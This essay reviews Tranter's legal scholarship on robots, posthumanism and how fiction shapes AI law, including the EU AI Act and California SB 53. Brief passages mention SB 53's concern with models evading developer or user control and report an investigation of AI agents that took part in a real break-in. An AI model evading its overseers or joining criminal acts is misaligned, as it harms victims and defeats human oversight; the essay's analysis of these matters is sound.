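The example closest to ordinary law is a delivery rider, whom Goding and Tranter describe in a single sentence as less an individual than an assemblage of bicycle, human, device and platform. They don't discuss the rider's legal liability, but the question would arise if a rider glanced down at the app's next instruction and hit a pedestrian.

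If the rider and the machine are separate, the pedestrian's lawyer looks for somebody at fault. The obvious candidate is the rider, who probably has little money. The platform replies that the rider is an independent contractor, and a business usually doesn't have to pay for a contractor's carelessness. The makers of the phone and the bicycle point out that nothing broke.

If the four parts are one arrangement, the lawyer asks for different facts, such as who set the delivery times, whether the app sends instructions to a rider who is moving, and what happens to riders who are late. The glance at the phone may then look less like one person's lapse and more like a regular result of this way of working. A court might find the platform negligent in how it designed the work, or a legislature might make platforms insure against such accidents.

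But an assemblage is not a legal person, so a court can't order it to pay damages. Lawmakers could give it legal personhood, as they do with companies, but someone would then have to fund it, and the platform might be glad to have victims claim against a poorly funded entity instead of the platform itself. Otherwise the court has to divide the damages among the parts, which means separating them again. Treating the parts as a single arrangement could also hurt a rider who breaks a leg, because the rider would rather claim as someone the platform injured than be treated as a component of what caused the injury.

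The main objection to the posthuman view is that a judgment has to name somebody. As Lemley and Casey (2019) explain in *Remedies for Robots*, courts are used to ordering people and companies to do things, or to stop, and they punish disobedience as contempt. Ordering a robot to stop is harder, and its owner may have done nothing wrong in any meaningful sense.

Goding and Tranter report that Casey and Lemley think blurred lines make a bright legal line more necessary. Casey and Lemley's own summary, in *You Might Be a Robot* (2020), is less strict. They say that not even experts have a decent definition of robots, and warn that some laws may already treat humans as robots. Where the law must decide what counts as a robot, they want it to do so case by case. They generally trust courts more than legislators to do this, and want any fixed definitions to be short-lived. The objection still holds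 in this weaker form, because a judge who accepts that rider and app are thoroughly mixed must still decide who pays.

Lawyers who write about accidents already deal with mixtures of human and machine control. Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots I*, study accidents in which a human operator partly controls the robot, and find no general formula for liability. Others disagree about whether existing law is adequate, though neither side needs a posthuman theory to make its argument. Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, thinks conventional liability can cope. The title adapts *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself", the doctrine under which a barrel falling out of a warehouse window is itself evidence of carelessness. *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?* (2020) disagrees, arguing that negligence and product liability both fail, partly because people can't predict or explain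 what AI-based robots do.

Goding and Tranter, who offer no liability rule, could reply that they are working at an earlier stage. They set two tasks for research. The first is to find out how digital systems now order people's lives, including who holds the power. The second is to imagine better arrangements with help from science fiction outside the Western mainstream. The first task could matter in the rider's case, because the contractor defence is most persuasive to someone who pictures the rider as a free individual with a phone, and research could show how little the rider decides. But employment lawyers can already argue this by asking who sets the pay and controls the work, and they do it by separating the rider from the company more carefully.

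### The machine that knows everything

Goding and Tranter expect these partial mixtures to last because the bodiless, all-knowing machine of films is "delayed" by the nature of data. They argue that collecting a fact strips it of its context, leaving a record that gets its meaning from other records, any of which someone can delete or corrupt. Data also accumulates faster than anyone can store or process it, and some of life is never recorded. They expect a machine that is sometimes right and often badly wrong, more a "digital Weird Uncle" than a Big Brother. Tranter had made much the same point in 2019, when he said that people's data-doubles don't match.

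AI systems have become far more capable since 2023, but most of that progress doesn't refute this claim. A system can get much better at mathematics or programming without learning anything about anyone's life. The phone's location history doesn't show what the rider saw just before the crash, and a more capable program can't reliably recover what nobody recorded.

Some of the argument has dated, though. Newer models can draw more from the same records, including the untidy text, images and sound that earlier software handled badly, so the volume of data is now less of an obstacle. Error rates also depend partly on the quality of the system, so the errors of 2023 aren't evidence of a permanent limit.

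The claim is also almost impossible to refute, because knowing everything is such a high standard, and even if true, it wouldn't help the rider much. A platform can set the pace of work with a location, a clock and a customer's rating, and it can drop a rider because of an incorrect record.

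## From legal scholars to regulators: does fiction shape AI law?

A law professor's image of robots matters much more if it reaches legislators. Tranter thinks it does, or at least that legislators draw on the same images, and his recent work suggests two ways this happens.

One possible route from fiction to AI law is through legal scholars. In *Hype and cultural imaginary in law and technology*, Robb and Tranter (2024) compare these scholars to technology entrepreneurs, who hype an invention to raise money. Scholars hype it to convince lawyers, policymakers and the public that the law needs to catch up. They have an incentive to do so, since an article concluding that existing law copes well is hard to make exciting.

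Anderson Schillig (2023) provides some independent support for this in *'Lex cryptographi(c)a,' 'cloud crypto land' or what?*, which uses the reception of blockchain, the shared ledger behind cryptocurrencies, to argue that legal writing goes through hype cycles. But blockchain has no famous monster in fiction. If lawyers can get overexcited about it anyway, then hype doesn't need science fiction, and evidence of hype in legal writing isn't evidence that science fiction influenced it.

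Robb and Tranter want scholars to take the speculative and emotional effects of the cultural imaginary seriously, rather than just stick to facts, so as to legislate for futures that people want. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), a study of narratives about AI risk, gives nearly the opposite advice. It rejects "speculative dogmatism" and favours pragmatic regulation. Robb and Tranter are right that a law about the future needs a guess about the future, but a scholar who offers one could at least say how likely it is.

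Fiction can also shape AI law through lawmaking itself. QUT advertised a student research project with Tranter, to run from November 2024 to February 2025, on how the cultural imaginary of AI influences regulation. The project aimed mainly to show how popular narratives "become transmitted into law through lawmaking procedures and processes", rather than to show that lawmakers still think of AI in terms of the killer robots of twentieth-century films.

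This is a better claim than the earlier ones about resemblance because procedures leave records. A researcher could look through a bill's drafts, hearings, expert reports and amendments to find where an image enters or drops out. But the project doesn't appear to have produced a published study. A chapter on AI imaginaries by Diogenes Casas Samper and Tranter is due in 2027.

### Plenty and harm

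The nearest thing to a published argument about AI legislation is a short introduction to a journal symposium. Arvidsson and Tranter (2026), in *Ordering of Human-Artificial Intelligent Constructs*, find two dominant imaginaries in legal discussion of AI, each with its own kind of law:

- In the imaginary of plenty, innovation brings wealth, leisure and profit. It calls for intellectual property, contracts and companies, with the state mostly out of the way.
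- In the imaginary of harm, a human creation turns on people or makes them obsolete. It calls for risk assessments, standards, perhaps licences, and specialist agencies.

Arvidsson and Tranter place the European Union's AI Act of 2024 under harm, but they also find the promise of abundance in it. On their reading, a strong regulatory state is supposed to let AI "deliver on its cornucopian potential while avoiding dystopian catastrophes".

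Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, reach a similar result. They code the Act and two related documents for futures, risks and responsible actors, and find a "dual imaginary of promise and risk". In the recitals, the numbered paragraphs that explain the reasons for a law, EU legislators write that AI brings benefits "across the entire spectrum of industries and social activities" but may also "cause harm to public interests and fundamental rights". Lavorgna, in *Sociotechnical imaginaries of artificial intelligence in EU law making*, notes that debates about crime similarly present AI as both a possible cause and a means of prevention.

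So the promise of plenty is plainly there, but "catastrophes" fits less well. Much of the Act concerns uses such as sorting job applications and judging who gets credit, where the worry is unfair treatment, which lawyers were arguing about long before AI.

Arvidsson and Tranter trace claims about AI futures to stories of "made life" that people have told for centuries. Oleart and Flores Moleón point instead to Silicon Valley's habit of treating social problems as technical ones, and they report that the tech sector spends more on lobbying in Brussels than any other. The two explanations are compatible, because a lobbyist may well choose a familiar story, but lobbying is much easier to check than the influence of stories.

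Arvidsson and Tranter also concede that the quarrel between supporters of free markets and supporters of the regulatory state is 150 years old and returns whenever a new technology causes alarm. This weakens their argument more than they seem to notice. If the same two camps form around every technology, stories about artificial beings can't explain much of the division over AI, though they could still explain its tone.

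Arvidsson and Tranter are more interested in what the camps share. Both camps treat AI as something outside society that either enriches people or hurts them. This is the old complaint about Frankenstein's monster, and Arvidsson and Tranter offer two other ways to think about AI.

In the first, Arvidsson and Tranter start from the fact that modern law grew up with writing, printing and files. Digital systems are taking over the work these once did, so they increasingly do what law does. A program that decides who gets a welfare payment applies a rule, whether or not any legislature passed that rule. Arvidsson and Tranter want legal scholars to ask which values such systems should contain, and complain that scholars have left this question to designers with thin ideas of fairness and transparency.

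The second is Haraway's. In the *Law, Technology and Humans* call for papers, *Interpellations and Orderings of AI-Human Constructs Symposium*, Arvidsson and Tranter describe AI and the human as "coproduced", each defined in relation to the other.

Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, is one example of what this might change. People usually picture the overseer as someone who stands outside the system and can stop it. Three contributors to the symposium, Joaquín Santuber, Mariana Costa Morais and Kristina Tica, built an installation in which visitors sit among screens and big red buttons while software picks out "threats" in video and responds to what they press. Arvidsson and Tranter describe the experience as alienating and exhausting. In this setting the overseer seems less like a guard than a part of the system that gets tired. An artwork can't establish how real overseers behave,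 but it suggests things for a regulator to measure, such as how often overseers overrule the machine late in a shift.

### Frankenstein in the European Parliament

The human paradigm is a set of three habits that Tranter and Goding found in legal scholarship: worrying about human futures, picturing robots in single bodies, and drawing a sharp line between robots and humans. Tranter hasn't published a comparison of AI legislation with this paradigm, so what follows is a rough test of his claim, not part of his evidence.

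The most promising text for Tranter is the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution asking the European Commission to propose legislation. It passed by 451 votes to 138, according to the Parliament's summary. Its first recital cites "Mary Shelley's Frankenstein's Monster", Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and Čapek. In SCL's *A Call to Regulate Frankenstein* (2017), a commentator writing for technology lawyers wondered whether the nineteenth or the twenty-first century had inspired the legislator.

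Members of the Parliament showed all three habits. They thought AI might in the long term "surpass human intellectual capacity", and they wanted humans to "have control over intelligent machines at all times". Their criteria for a smart robot included "at least a minor physical support" and "absence of life in the biological sense". They also held that, for now, responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot".

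Other passages fit badly, including the section on medical devices. There the Parliament recognised that robotic parts in or on the body "may change our concepts about the healthy human body", and considered what happens to a patient whose manufacturer stops issuing software updates. It proposed that manufacturers give their designs, including source code, to independent bodies that could maintain the devices. Although the document opens with Frankenstein, this is the kind of concrete duty that Goding and Tranter's talk of kinship lacked.

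The Parliament also treated Asimov oddly, interpreting a short story as if it were a statute. It wrote that his Laws "must be regarded as being directed at the designers ...", because nobody can convert them into machine code. This interpretation discards Asimov's central device, rules inside the robot. It leaves the principle that people who make and run dangerous machines should answer for them, which was already roughly the position under product liability law.

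The proposal that sounds most like science fiction is to give the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". It comes last in a list of six options, after compulsory insurance and several kinds of compensation fund. The Parliament worried that when a robot makes its own decisions, a victim may find nobody to sue. An electronic person could owe the compensation itself, as a company can. The robot wouldn't have to become human first, as Data hopes to. The idea didn't last, and the AI Act creates no such status.

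Tranter's project needed records like this drafting history. A draft of May 2016 warned that AI surpassing human intellect could threaten humanity's ability "to ensure the survival of the species". The adopted text still refers to AI surpassing human intellectual capacity but drops the warning about survival, the most frightening claim. It keeps the decorative reference to Frankenstein. It therefore seems unlikely that the myth shaped the law in this case.

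### Laws that need no robot

The newer laws don't require AI to have a body. The AI Act defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that infers from its input "how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". Those outputs may influence "physical or virtual environments", so both chatbots and robot arms can qualify.

*California SB 53* (2025) regulates developers of the most powerful AI models, identified by the computing power used in training. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar in scope. Both laws apply whether or not a model has a robotic body. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, written while SB 53 was still a bill, describes both as applying only to large developers of frontier models.

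The worry about human futures is still present in SB 53. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* summarises the law's catastrophic risks as killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over a billion dollars of damage. The dangerous capabilities include helping to create weapons of mass destruction, evading the control of a developer or user, and committing acts that would be crimes "if they were committed by a human".

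The sharp line between people and machines also survives. Under the AI Act, AI should be "a tool for people", and SB 53 compares a machine's conduct to a human criminal's. SB 53 has an ordinary reason for the comparison, though. Legislators wrote criminal law for humans, so they describe a machine's equivalent of theft as conduct that would be theft if a human had committed it.

"Evade" does suggest a fugitive, much as Lemley and Casey's "infiltrate" suggested a spy. Perhaps fiction now influences the law mainly through single words. *The Artificial in "Artificial Intelligence"* (Novelli, Floridi and colleagues, 2026) studies how imagination shapes AI regulation and covers metaphors such as the black box and hallucination, neither of which comes from a robot film.

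The California legislators attributed their concern to testimony at hearings and an expert report commissioned by the governor, both of which they said reflected advances that could pose "potential catastrophic risk". Tranter could answer that experts watch science fiction too. They do, but if that counts as evidence for his thesis, no law could count as evidence against it.

On the whole, the test counts against the strong version of the claim. Legislators dropped the robot body, the most distinctive of the three habits, once software became the main concern, as one would expect if they follow the technology. The other two habits persist, but it is hard to imagine a safety law without them, since it has to protect somebody and impose duties on somebody. There is more support for Arvidsson and Tranter's broader point about AI as a "thing", because all these laws treat AI as an object that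 a developer makes and releases. But product law treats household appliances the same way, so this approach need not come from fiction.

### Fears that turn out to be true

Rosborough (2021), in *Science Fiction and AI*, asks how far lawmakers should regulate new technologies according to the mythology that literature has built around them. The question also came up in law professor Nicolas Petit's presentation to the European Parliament's special committee on AI. The question is fair, but it can suggest that a fear is mistaken because it comes from a novel.

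H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a novel in 1914. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932, worked out the idea of a nuclear chain reaction the next year, and tried to keep his patent secret. He later said that he knew what a chain reaction would mean because he had read Wells, and he was right to be afraid. This is an unusually clear case of fiction's influence, because we know who read the book, when he read it and what he decided.

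Where a fear came from is a separate question from whether it is justified. Tranter mostly avoids confusing the two, since he usually criticizes a picture for what it hides. Arvidsson and Tranter come closer to confusing them when they say that predictions about AI rest "not necessarily on hard evidence" but on old stories. Some predictions do rest on old stories, which is a good reason to look for evidence, and that evidence should then decide whether they are justified.

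In August 2026 METR and Redwood Research, which both study risks from AI, published an investigation of AI agents that took part in a real break-in. Greenblatt (2026) summarised it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The agents had no bodies, which supports Tranter's view that lawyers should stop looking for metal men. But the episode also gives lawyers grounds, independent of fiction like Čapek's, for worrying about human futures.

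### The angry editors

In the same month, Tranter wrote about robots in a very different mood. In *Welcome to the 'Slop-verse'. AI and Writing about Law and Technology*, Tranter, Creagh and Crawley (2026) complain about AI-written manuscripts sent to *Law, Technology and Humans*, the journal Tranter founded. The journal received 75 per cent more submissions in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and the editors were rejecting 96 per cent without sending them to reviewers. Many of the submissions cited works that don't exist. The editors write that "we do not want to hear what the robots have to say", and they are also angry at Big Tech.

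Three years earlier Goding and Tranter had called the robot kin.

The anger at Big Tech is consistent with that, because someone can regard a machine as kin and still object to the company that owns it. Goding and Tranter had asked scholars to find out who holds power in digital systems, and much of the editorial does so. It describes large language models as "sociotechnical assemblages" and blames universities that reward quantity, publishers that sell academic work as training data, and scholars whose prose was already becoming "roboticised". The judges in Calo's study used "robot" in a similar sense, to mean a person acting without discretion.

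The editors' anger at the robots is harder to reconcile. They call the language model "a future killer" and say that giving it too large a role in making meaning "diminishes our humanity". They remind readers that the journal's title refers to humans, not robots. Apart from the body, this is the human paradigm. They even use the two imaginaries that Arvidsson and Tranter wanted lawyers to get beyond, describing Big Tech's "cornucopian promises that melt into dystopian realities".

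They also claim that such text can't produce new knowledge. This is wrong as a general claim about AI, since AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. The claim is more persuasive about legal scholarship, where an argument depends heavily on its wording.

The editors' choice of fiction is awkward for them. They praise Asimov's story "Galley Slave" because its proofreading robot doesn't pretend to be human. They leave out that the person who manipulates the robot into spoiling a professor's book is the professor himself. He frames the robot because he fears that machines will take over the craft of scholarship and leave scholars with nothing to do but give orders. The editors, who recommend the Arts and Crafts movement as a model, have much the same fear.

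Perhaps kinship was never meant to include a right to publish. The editors could make their case without mentioning robots, by saying that readers want somebody to have thought an argument through and to stand behind it. That standard depends on what the author did, and it allows a good deal of mixing between human and machine work. The editors' own declaration takes this approach. They admit that AI was part of their word processor and searches, but say they didn't directly use a language model to find ideas or polish the text, except for one paragraph they gave Microsoft's Copilot as a joke.

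In practice, the editors still have to decide how much AI text to allow. David Tilt, another contributor to the symposium, expects patent law to adopt the idea that people stop counting as inventors once AI has done a large enough share of the work. The editors already treat authors in a similar way, rejecting some manuscripts even after peer review when they learn how much of the text is AI-generated.

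They acknowledge that the method can go wrong, because the supposed signs of AI writing are often signs of someone writing in a second language. They call the result cruel, yet they advise authors to run manuscripts through AI detectors before submitting. Casey and Lemley warned that laws might treat humans as robots by mistake. A scholar who wrote every word of an article would be treated this way if it were rejected as machine-made because of its careful English.
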